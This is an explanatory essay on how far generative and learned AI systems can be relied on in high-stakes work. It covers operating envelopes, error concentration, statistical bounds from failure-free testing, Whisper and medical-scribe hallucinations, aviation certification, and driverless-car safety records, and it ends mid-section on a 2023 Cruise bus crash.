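# Where generative models can be relied on in high-stakes work: operating limits, error bounds and clustered errors

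## What an operating envelope is, and why an average error rate does not give one

Generative models are programs that produce new text, images, sound or code after being fitted to very large collections of examples. The most widely used kind, the large language model, extends a passage of text piece by piece, each time picking a continuation that is probable given what came before. Probable text is often true, but the basic procedure does not check it against the facts. Some of the output therefore consists of hallucinations, which are statements presented as fact that are false or that their supposed source does not support.

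A false date can be checked against an encyclopaedia, but an invented symptom in a medical summary can be found only by comparing the summary with the original conversation. Even then, the error rate depends on what counts as an error. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) describes an automatic judge that compared medical notes with the transcripts of 100 consultations. Using a literal rule, the judge put the mean hallucination rate at 35.2%. The supposed hallucinations included the generic drug name lisinopril, where the transcript had the brand name Zestril. Using a rule that accepted synonyms and ordinary clinical inference, the judge put the rate at 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found.

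### The four parts of an envelope

Engineers usually vouch for a machine only within an operating envelope, which has four parts: stated conditions, evidence that the machine performs acceptably inside them, a way to detect that it has left them, and a safe response when it does. For example, a manufacturer might rate a pump for surrounding air between 0 and 40 °C after testing it across that range, especially at both ends. A thermometer on the housing measures the air temperature, and a switch cuts the power above 40 °C. Regulators of aircraft and self-driving cars call the stated conditions an operational design domain, but an envelope also needs a way to detect and respond to departures from those conditions, as the thermometer and switch do here.

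Some researchers want to apply the whole arrangement to AI systems that act on their own. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes a design in which a monitor estimates the state of the world. If the system leaves its domain, every guarantee lapses and a fallback is triggered. The conditions cover what is permitted as well as what is physically possible. For example, a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy may bar it at certain hours. *Assured autonomy* (2025) adds that each safeguard needs a measurable signal, an action fixed in advance and a named person to receive the case. Both papers are proposals and offer no field data.

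Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, point out that simple sensor checks suffice for a machine with a temperature range. No comparable check exists for free text typed into a language model. Temperature is a single ordered quantity, so a pump that runs well at 20 °C and at 30 °C will almost certainly run well at 25 °C. Two questions to a language model may differ by only one word and still differ greatly in difficulty. An operator can measure a request's length or recognise its language, but neither does much to predict whether the answer will be true.

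The problem is worse for general-purpose models, which come without stated operating conditions. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that without such conditions, the number of possible applications makes the models' risk intractable to evaluate, and recommends that developers write down an operational domain for each use. Ryan and McDermid doubt that this is enough. People describe the domain in human terms, such as fog, rain or road layout, but a learned model responds to patterns in arrays of numbers, so its limits may not match the ones people list. They give the example of an image recogniser that labelled street art on a building as a bus, in a scene that no human driver would have listed as difficult. They would rather probe the model to find the domain in which it actually works, but admit that they do not know how feasible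 this is.

### Operational profile and error concentration

Software engineers faced a similar problem long before language models. Any serious program has far too many possible inputs to test them all, and an input that works can differ by a single bit from one that fails. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) advised testers to draw cases according to the program's operational profile, meaning the inputs it receives in use and their relative frequencies, until the results support a chosen failure rate at a chosen level of confidence.

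Khlaaf objects to measuring software safety through random failures. Hardware components fail at random, for example through radiation, whereas software fails systematically, wherever its design is wrong, and a failure rate does little to uncover the design fault. Musa and Ackerman, however, treat the requests as random, not the program. A test drawn from the profile estimates how often users will run into the faults but does not locate them.

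That gap matters most when errors fall disproportionately on certain inputs, users or tasks (error concentration). Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests, of which 9,800 are ordinary and 200 are of a harder kind.

| Kind of request | Requests | Failure rate | Expected failures | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,800 | 0.2% | 19.6 | about 20% |
| Hard | 200 | 40% | 80 | about 80% |
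| All | 10,000 | 1.0% | 99.6 | 100% |

The average of 1.0% is correct, but it doesn't match what any user experiences. Users with ordinary requests see one failure in 500, users with hard ones see two in five, and about 80% of the errors fall on 2% of the requests. Suppose hard requests grow to 10% of the total, perhaps because a new department starts using the system. Out of 10,000 requests, the 9,000 ordinary ones now produce 18 failures and the 1,000 hard ones produce 400. The average has risen to 4.2%, although the model has not changed.

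Measured figures show the same effect, though it is smaller. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 91% of questions correctly on one set of reading questions and 55% on another. A user who draws nine questions in ten from the easier set would see about 87% correct answers, while one who draws nine in ten from the harder set would see about 59%. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84%, the same change lowers the result by only about five points. (The 55% deserves some caution, because the paper's description of its own plots ranks GPT-4o above two models that outscore it in the results table.) The researchers based the profile in these experiments on the sizes of the test sets, as a stand-in that they do not recommend for real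 deployments. Few operators of language models can say what their true profile is, and according to a volume from the National Academies Press, it must include infrequent and exceptional cases as well as common ones.

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a tester does know the profile, draws n requests from it at random, and finds no failure. How high could the true failure rate p still be? Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would still have a 5% chance:

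(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which leaves p ≈ 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for samples of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. It takes 300 tests without an error to support a claim that the error rate is below 1%, and 30,000 to support a claim that it is below one in 10,000.

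The rule also shows how little a small review can establish. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI tool to help draft 7,545 clinic notes and rated 356 of them for errors. If those 356 had been chosen at random and all had been free of errors, the upper limit on the share of notes with errors would still have been 0.84%, or about 60 of the 7,545 notes.

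The bound holds only if the tests are drawn from real use in the same proportions, the system does not change, the tester recognises each failure when it occurs, and one result does not influence the next. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also assume that results are independent, so they confine their method to single tasks in fresh sessions. A model that carries memory from task to task, or works through a long chain of actions, violates that assumption.

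Even where all of this holds, the bound applies only to the average. A random test of 300 cases from the example above contains about six hard requests. The model, whose true error rate is 1.0%, passes all 300 about one time in twenty. The tester may then claim "below 1%" for the whole mix. For the hard requests alone, however, six passes give an upper limit of 39% (using the exact formula, because 3/n is inaccurate for so few cases). To show that hard requests also fail less than 1% of the time, the tester needs about 300 of them. Finding that many takes about 15,000 random draws, or a deliberate search by someone who already knows what makes requests hard. Statisticians therefore distinguish a guarantee on average from one that holds within each named group.

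### The Whisper transcriber

Speech transcription is a well-documented example. OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-to-text system, in September 2022. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 13,140 recordings, each about a sentence long, from interviews with 437 people. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury, often from a stroke; the others were a control group. The researchers transcribed the recordings in April 2023 and again in May, then checked by hand the cases in which the two transcripts differed by several words and contained more than the speaker had said.

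In 187 recordings, or 1.4%, Whisper added text that was not in the audio. One speaker said someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and the transcript added a blood-soaked stroller. These recordings produced 312 transcripts with invented text. The researchers judged 38% of these transcripts harmful because they contained violence or sexual innuendo, made-up names, relationships or illnesses, or false signs of authority such as a web address. The true rate of invented text was probably higher, since the method missed invented text that was the same in both transcripts of a recording.

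Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia, against 1.2% of those of the control group. The gap remained (1.8% against 1.1%) when the researchers compared speakers of similar age, sex, race and education. They suspected that silence in the recordings was the cause. Recordings of speakers with aphasia contained no detectable voice for 41% of their length on average, against 15% in the control group, and recordings with invented text were silent for more of their length than the rest (29% against 26%).

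Software can measure the silence in a recording, which makes silence closer to a usable gauge of when a model is likely to fail than anything in a typed question, but it is a weak gauge on ordinary speech. Within the aphasia group, the silent share was 42.4% where Whisper invented text and 40.6% where it did not, so any cut-off would probably have rejected many good recordings for each bad one.

Whisper fails much more often on recordings that contain no speech. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański and colleagues tested it on such sounds, for which the correct transcript is empty. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of them, according to the summary in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse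 AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.88% for the same version on another set of non-speech recordings, which fell to 27.33% when the researchers adjusted the model's internal signals. A system with an error rate near 1% on one mix of recordings can therefore fail on a large share of another.

The 1.4% figure is out of date. When Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 recordings through Whisper again in December 2023, after an update, only 12 still produced invented text. They found none in the output of five competing companies on the same recordings, and concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen those recordings because Whisper had failed on them, which biased the comparison against it. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) later found the fault in four other recognisers, which produced text for between 25% and 36% of a set of noise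 recordings. On speech, recent systems can have very low hallucination rates that still vary widely between kinds of speech. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports that one model's rate was 0.007% on English test sets and 1.778% on speech that switches between languages, roughly 250 times as high.

### Later findings in medical transcription

Many doctors now use "AI scribes", which listen to a consultation and draft the note. The steps after transcription introduce further errors. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences related to notes from language models. The researchers found hallucinations at a rate of 1.47% and omissions at 3.45%. They classed 44% of the hallucinations as significant, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment.

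Errors in the notes are concentrated too. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* covers 327 nursing records and uses an automatic metric to measure the unsupported share of each output. When the model worked from human transcripts, the mean across all records was 2.35%, but only 28 records contained any unsupported content, and the unsupported share in those records averaged about 27%. With a speech recogniser not tuned for the task, the number of affected records rose to 65.

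Recording conditions matter too. TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* describes a comparison of 11 AI scribes with human clinicians. The scribes performed less consistently when there was background noise, when speakers wore face masks and when they were not native English speakers. An operator could write such conditions into an envelope. The errors themselves are harder to catch. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* reports that hallucinations occurred in Whisper's output but were not widespread. Its main concern is mistakes that read naturally, such as "upper left canine" for "upper right canine". Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* reports that a tool in England changed a scan result of "null demyelination" to demyelination, a sign of serious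 nerve disease.

Newer products have not removed the problem. Lukac and colleagues ran a trial comparing two AI scribes with doctors' usual ways of writing notes. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, reports some relief from burnout but clinically significant inaccuracies from both scribes. Ontario's auditor general examined the province's procurement tests and found at least one inaccuracy from each of the 20 approved vendors, according to Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients*. The responsible minister replied that the errors arose in testing, not in visits with patients. About 5,000 doctors in the province were using scribes by then, and the auditor's finding does not give them an error rate or the conditions in which to expect errors.

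## Aviation certification: written limits, test coverage and the place given to language models

Designers first calculate an airliner's flight envelope, the combinations of speed, altitude, weight and load in which it can fly safely. If the aircraft flies too slowly, the air separates from the wing and lift drops sharply (a stall). If it flies too fast, the air can make the wings or tail vibrate with growing force (flutter). Hard manoeuvres also multiply the load on the wings, and a large airliner must bear at least 2.5 times its weight without lasting damage.

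Test pilots then fly to the edges of the flight envelope. They slow the aircraft until it stalls, at different weights and flap settings, and they dive it beyond the highest speed that airline crews may use. In flutter tests they accelerate in small steps, shake the structure at each speed and go faster only if the vibration dies away. They cannot test every point inside the envelope, but they do not need to, because the forces on an aircraft mostly change smoothly enough for engineers to calculate them between the tested points.

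The regulator approves the limits, and the manufacturer prints them in the limitations section of the flight manual. Pilots must obey them by law. On the Airbus A320, for example, the maximum operating speed is 350 knots or Mach 0.82, whichever is lower. Instruments measure the speed, an alarm sounds a few knots above the limit, and if the pilot still accelerates, the flight-control computers raise the nose. The A320 thus has all four parts of an operating envelope, and instruments can measure every quantity involved.

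### How engineers assure the software

The computers that raise the nose run software, whose behavior does not change smoothly between tested points. Aviation regulators therefore accept a different kind of evidence for it, set out in the industry standard DO-178C (2011). Engineers first grade each program by the worst effect its failure could have, and the grade determines how much evidence they must produce.

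| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | Every condition, shown to matter by itself |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | No requirement |
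| E | No effect on safety | No requirement |

Each level from C upwards includes the demands of the levels below it. At every level, the work starts from written requirements. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that developers must connect the software's behaviour to these requirements and test each one, including with invalid inputs and degraded sensor data. They then measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. Code that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for.

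The demand at Level A has the name modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Consider a simplified rule for reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing and could destroy it in the air. The software allows reverse thrust if there is weight on the wheels and either the wheels are turning or the radio altimeter shows less than 10 feet. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Weight on wheels | Wheels turning | Below 10 feet | Correct result |
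|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Allow |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Refuse |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Refuse |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Allow |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the weight on the wheels, and the result changes, so that condition affects the result by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the turning wheels, and tests 3 and 4 for the height. If a programmer reversed the height comparison and wrote "above 10 feet", test 1 would still pass, even though it runs every statement. Test 2 would pass too, and together the two tests give the decision both outcomes, which satisfies Level B. Only tests 3 and 4 would fail and reveal the mistake. MC/DC also keeps the number of tests manageable as rules grow. A rule with ten conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, but MC/DC can need as few as 11 tests.

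All this checks the code against its requirements, but it cannot show that a requirement is wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The software did what its designers had specified, but they had let it rely on a single sensor, which gave false readings on both flights.

### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

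The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expect each catastrophic failure condition of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this limit from a rough calculation. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and system faults caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them.

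For hardware, engineers can reach such a figure by multiplying failure rates. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, which engineers can measure on a test bench, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But two copies of one program contain the same mistakes, so engineers would have to measure the program's failure rate directly.

The 3/n rule applies to operating hours as well as test cases. To claim with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, a tester needs about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years to accumulate those hours, and strictly speaking, the count would start again whenever someone changed the software.

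Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined ways round this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One was to record how failures become rarer as programmers remove faults, and to extrapolate the trend. They found that this also takes too much testing, since the faults that remain near the end take the longest to appear. Another was to have separate teams write several versions of the program, but that helps only to the extent that the versions fail independently, and no feasible experiment could establish that at such low failure rates.

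Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by calculating how confident a tester can be after a test with no failures. If the tester initially treats every failure rate as equally likely and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that the program will run for another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 10,000 failure-free hours, the program has an even chance of completing another 10,000, but only about one chance in 100,000 of completing a billion. A tester who is confident about the billion hours must have been almost as confident before the test began.

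Process evidence is meant to supply that earlier confidence. Requirements reviews, traced code, structural coverage and independent checks each remove some opportunities for design faults, and regulators treat them together as sufficient for the level of risk. Nobody has shown how to convert this evidence into a failure rate. DO-178C warns that a software level does not imply one, so safety engineers cannot enter "Level A" into a calculation as one in a billion. The case for the method rests on engineering judgement and the good service record of software approved under it.

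### What breaks when the program is learned

A neural network, the kind of program behind both image recognisers and language models, consists of a small amount of ordinary code and a very large table of numbers called weights. The code repeatedly multiplies the inputs by the weights and adds up the results. Training on examples sets the weights, which determine almost everything the network does.

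An engineer learns very little about a neural network from structural coverage, because a tester could come close to full statement coverage by running the network on a single photograph. Traceability also fails, because an engineer can point to the line of code that checks for weight on the wheels but not to the network weights that meet the requirement "recognise a runway". The requirement itself is incomplete, because nobody can define in words every arrangement of pixels that shows a runway, so the training pictures supply much of the definition.

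*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that developers have fitted some learned systems into the conventional certification process, up to Level C, for selected uses such as reading runway signs. Level C excludes functions whose failure would probably kill someone. Above Level C, the standard verification methods are insufficient. The paper also cites a systematic review, which found that formal proof, monitoring during operation and restrictions on a system's design each meet only some of the certification objectives.

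EASA's approach, "learning assurance", moves much of the burden of proof from the code to the data. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of EASA's latest guidance, describes the process as a W made of two Vs. In the first V, developers set requirements for the data, collect it, train the model and test it on examples not used in training. In the second, they install the trained model on the aircraft's hardware and verify it there. EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system, and aims for bounded, manageable uncertainty.

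The data must be complete, covering all the conditions in which the system will work, and representative, containing those conditions in the proportions found in service. These requirements can conflict, because a representative set contains few examples of a rare condition such as a low sun straight ahead. Developers therefore have to collect extra examples of difficult conditions, then correct for the oversampling when they estimate the overall error rate.

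They also have to be careful about what they count as a separate test. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second during the last minute of an approach records 1,800 images, but they all show one runway in one kind of weather. Under the 3/n rule, they are much closer to one test than to 1,800.

### Writing the limits for a camera

Developers cannot trace each behaviour of a learned component to a requirement, so EASA relies on the operational design domain (ODD), the written list of conditions the component is designed for. Developers show that an output arose within conditions they had declared and tested, rather than that it follows from a particular rule. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA calls this a "proxy" for traceability.

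EASA's concept paper of 2024 uses a camera-based landing guide as one of its examples. An ODD for a system of that kind might contain the following entries (the values here are illustrative):

| Condition | Written limit | How the aircraft checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 0.5 to 5 km | Satellite position and airport database |
| Angle of approach | 2.5° to 3.5° | Satellite position and altimeter |
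| Visibility | At least 5 km | Airport weather report |
| Sun | At least 10° above the horizon if it is ahead of the aircraft | Clock, position and heading |
| Runway | Paved, with standard markings, on an approved list | Airport database |

If any of these conditions fails, the system stops giving guidance and the crew lands using the other instruments. The sun entry combines two quantities because a low sun matters only when it is in front of the camera. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, call the list of quantities and ranges the "taxonomy" of an ODD and the relations among them its "ontology". They consider the relations much harder to define, and almost impossible to write in advance when they depend on something as complex as weather.

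*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about the whole system into an operational design domain (ODD) for its learned part, and then into requirements for each network inside it. EASA therefore leaves much of this work to developers.

Limits are no easier to define for images than for text, and a small change to an image can mislead a network. The camera's operational design domain (ODD) is still useful because it describes the physical conditions that produce the image, such as distance, weather and sunlight. These conditions largely determine how a runway will look, and other instruments on the aircraft can measure them.

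### Writing the limits for a language model

Suppose a developer tries to write the same kind of list for a language model that answers mechanics' questions from an aircraft's maintenance manual.

| Condition | Can the developer write a limit? | Can software check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Yes: one named manual and revision | Yes |
| Language | Yes: English | Yes, nearly always |
| Length | Yes: up to 500 words | Yes |
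| Topic | Partly: "hydraulics" has no sharp edge | Only with another model, which can be wrong |
| Wording | No: no scale orders the ways of asking a question | No |
| False assumptions | Only as a wish: "the question contains none" | Only by someone who knows the subject |
| Difficulty for the model | No: it has no agreed unit | No |

The first three limits are useful, especially specifying the manual, which gives people a source to check every answer against. But a user can still ask a short English question about the right revision and request the tightening torque for a bolt that the part does not have, and the model may supply one. Most of the conditions that determine whether an answer will be true are in the lower half of the table, where the developer cannot specify a limit or measure whether the condition is met.

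This weakens the fourth part of the envelope, a safe response. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warned in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that an AI system at the limits of its ODD may stop answering, or may offer made-up solutions without alerting the user. The crew can turn to another source if the system stops answering, but they have no reason to do so if it gives them a made-up answer.

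The developer could list everything in the domain by replacing free text with menus. Menus for 40 components and 25 kinds of task would allow 1,000 possible requests, and an engineer could check the answer to each. But the operator could then store the checked answers and show those, without using a generative model. A language model is useful largely because it accepts questions that nobody has listed, which also means the developer can't write a complete list of them.

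### Deriving the limits from recorded data

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, propose to draw the ODD from data instead of having experts write it. They start with recorded operating conditions, each a point with a value for every measured quantity. Each retained point becomes an "anchor" surrounded by a smooth hill, which is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new condition x, each anchor i gives a value αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1, and the method combines them:

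α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

The condition counts as inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. For example, crosswind alone might have anchors at 5 and 10 knots, hills 2 knots wide and a threshold of 0.5. At 7.5 knots, each anchor contributes 0.46, which combines to 0.71, so that crosswind is inside the ODD. At 13 knots, the nearer anchor contributes 0.32 and the other almost nothing, so that crosswind is outside.

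The researchers set the threshold using held-back recorded conditions, so that the method wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of acceptable ones. They can also supply points known to lie outside. If the formula gives one of these points too high a value, the method shrinks the hill that contributes most to that value, and repeats this until all of the points are excluded.

The hills stay close to the conditions the aircraft met, whereas simpler methods draw one outer boundary around all the data. If the recordings include light winds in fog and strong winds in clear air, a straight-sided boundary around both may take in moderately strong winds in haze, although no aircraft in the data flew in them. The method also gives the same result whatever the order of the records, which a certifying engineer needs in order to repeat the analysis.

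Christensen and colleagues report validating the method on synthetic benchmarks and a real aviation case. They also prove that, under stated assumptions, the volume of the derived region converges on that of the true one as data accumulates. That result concerns the region's shape, and separate tests are still needed to show whether the learned system performs acceptably within it, because a recorded condition shows only that an aircraft was there. The method merges near-identical records and keeps the number of visits only as supporting evidence, so one flight in a given crosswind extends the ODD as far as a thousand would.

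Their test for comparing two ODDs has a similar limit. They treat two ODDs as similar if both can generate the same outputs, apart from negligible exceptions. They acknowledge that this ignores how often each output occurs and how dangerous it is.

Applying the method to a language model would require measured quantities in which nearby points behave alike. A neural network can turn sentences into lists of numbers, and it tends to place sentences with similar meanings close together. Two questions that differ by one word may therefore be close together even though the model answers one correctly and the other wrongly. The conversion would also add another learned component. Christensen and colleagues exclude neural networks that detect unfamiliar inputs for this reason, since such a detector would need its own training, assurance and ODD.

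### Language models in EASA's documents

EASA classed generative AI based on large language models as "hybrid AI", which combines different techniques, in Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI (March 2024). The guidance in that issue covered only machine learning and deep learning, and left hybrid AI and other categories to later issues. Language models are themselves a product of deep learning, so the boundary was more administrative than technical. The paper was not binding and set out objectives for systems that assist people or work with them.

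EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03, the draft of the next version, on 3 June and accepted comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit rules and facts) and advanced automation, in which the responsible person may be remote or absent. The agency's announcement does not mention language models or a limit on how critical their tasks may be.

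*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* is more specific. The post reports that the draft explicitly covers language models and opens a "cautious door" to off-the-shelf models, including language models, under strict limits on criticality and with careful performance evaluation. It does not give the highest criticality level allowed or quote the relevant passage. The claim that EASA would allow such models up to a set criticality level therefore rests on a secondary account, and a developer could not plan a product around it.

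The account does fit EASA's approach elsewhere. The agency told Halldale that its first proposed AI rules initially limit how critical AI systems can be and forbid safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service. Those limits cover AI in general, so they do not confirm a special cap for language models. The post also reports that Issue 03 covers only AI built for specific jobs in defined contexts. A developer would then have to present a general-purpose model as a component for one named task, with a matching ODD, and would face the same difficulties that arise with the maintenance assistant.

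According to the post, the same draft would let EASA lower the required assurance level by one step if a system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Earlier certification practice took into account only the harm a system could do by failing.

The proposed rules are at an early stage. EASA published them as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Public comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had not yet published its responses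 or the second proposal.

In parallel, an industry committee is writing a technical standard, ARP6983/ED-324. The committee belongs to SAE, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which writes European aviation equipment standards. In June, ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the planned publication date as the end of 2026. A manufacturer who wanted to certify a learned system that autumn therefore had draft guidance from EASA, proposed rules and an unfinished standard.

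Language models may be easier to introduce into aviation for work on the ground. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation regulators, EASA (2026) wrote that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If the output is used in safety-related work without that check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. A language model could therefore draft a maintenance procedure for a qualified engineer to check line by line against the approved data. The safety case would depend on the engineer's check, which also limits how much time the model can save.

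*Pre-Flight* (2026) shows why that check is needed. It tests language models with 300 multiple-choice questions on airport ground operations, aviation regulations and general aviation knowledge. The best model tested, released in 2026, answered 82.7% correctly and got about 52 questions wrong. The best score in early 2025 was roughly 75%. Aviation professionals scored about 95% in an informal quiz at a conference, although few took part. *Pre-Flight* is intended for operations that are not safety-critical, and it treats testing of this kind as a precondition for using language models even there.

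## Automated driving: limits tested on the road, and the argument drawn from them about weapons

Automated driving systems use neural networks to detect objects in camera images and laser scans, predict how those objects will move and choose a path for the car. Most of these systems are not generative models, but like language models they learn their behaviour from training examples. Driverless taxis are the largest public trial of operational design domains (ODDs) for learned systems. They have covered hundreds of millions of miles within written limits, while aviation still works mainly from draft guidance.

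### Written conditions and unknown hazards

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE that sorts driving automation into six levels. An ODD may limit a system to certain weather, places and times of day, and may require certain traffic or road features to be present or absent. At Level 3, a person must take over when the system prompts them to. At Level 4, the system must handle its own failures and stop safely without help, but it drives only inside its ODD. A Level 5 system would drive anywhere a person could. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, classes its system as Level 4.

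The international standard ISO 34503 (2023) provides vocabulary for writing the list under three headings. Scenery covers fixed surroundings such as road types, junctions and school zones. Environmental conditions cover weather, light and radio connections. Dynamic elements cover other road users and the car's own speed. A developer might write that a taxi may use city streets by day and night, in light rain but not in snow, at up to 45 mph.

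The developer then has to support the list with evidence, and may have to narrow the conditions if the evidence falls short. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, compares several published schemes for writing ODDs and finds that they overlap a lot, though none is presented as complete. He suggests starting with a coarse list and adding detail where experience shows the car is sensitive, for example to bright, low-angle sunlight.

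A car can also cause harm when nothing in it has broken and it is inside its ODD. ISO 21448 (2022) deals with such cases. It sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous (the examples here are illustrative):

| | Safe behaviour | Hazardous behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Known scenario | A bus pulls out in daylight, and the car has braked correctly in tests | Low sun blinds the cameras, so the developers add a sensor or exclude the condition |
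| Unknown scenario | Nobody has thought of a carnival float, but the car stops for it | Nobody has thought of a bus that bends in the middle, and the car runs into it |

Developers reduce known hazards by changing the car or its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to drive. They look for unknown hazards through analysis, simulation and long test drives. Nobody can count the unknown hazards that remain, so the developers' safety argument can rest only on how rarely new ones turn up.

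### How far a fleet must drive

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, asked in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far a driverless fleet must travel to show that it kills no more people per mile than human drivers do. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

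Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure. That figure concerns deaths alone, but Waymo's comparison with human drivers also counts serious injuries, which are far more common and can therefore be assessed over fewer miles. Waymo estimates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death. Its cars had about three, or 95% fewer. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury, roughly 183 against 1,024.

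Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that the regulator requires and publishes, and it counted crashes regardless of fault. It adjusted the figures for human drivers to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and to account for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police. It did not correct the serious-injury figures for underreporting, which probably understates its advantage there. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance. The result applies to Waymo's ODD and cannot be extended to country roads or snow.

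*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than the general driving population. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes when the fleet had driven 96 million miles. The crash most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel fell off, not because of the software.

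The average is less informative about any one city. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had none in 8.6 million miles. By the 3/n rule, that record is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.22. The Atlanta data alone therefore do not yet show that the cars are safer than human drivers there.

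### A bus that bends

In March 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, ran into the back of a city bus in San Francisco. The bus had two rigid sections connected by a flexible joint. Mary Cummings, in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), writes that such a crash had seemed nearly impossible at low speed because the car had a laser range-finder. She says the sensors detected the bus but the software in effect filtered out its rear section.

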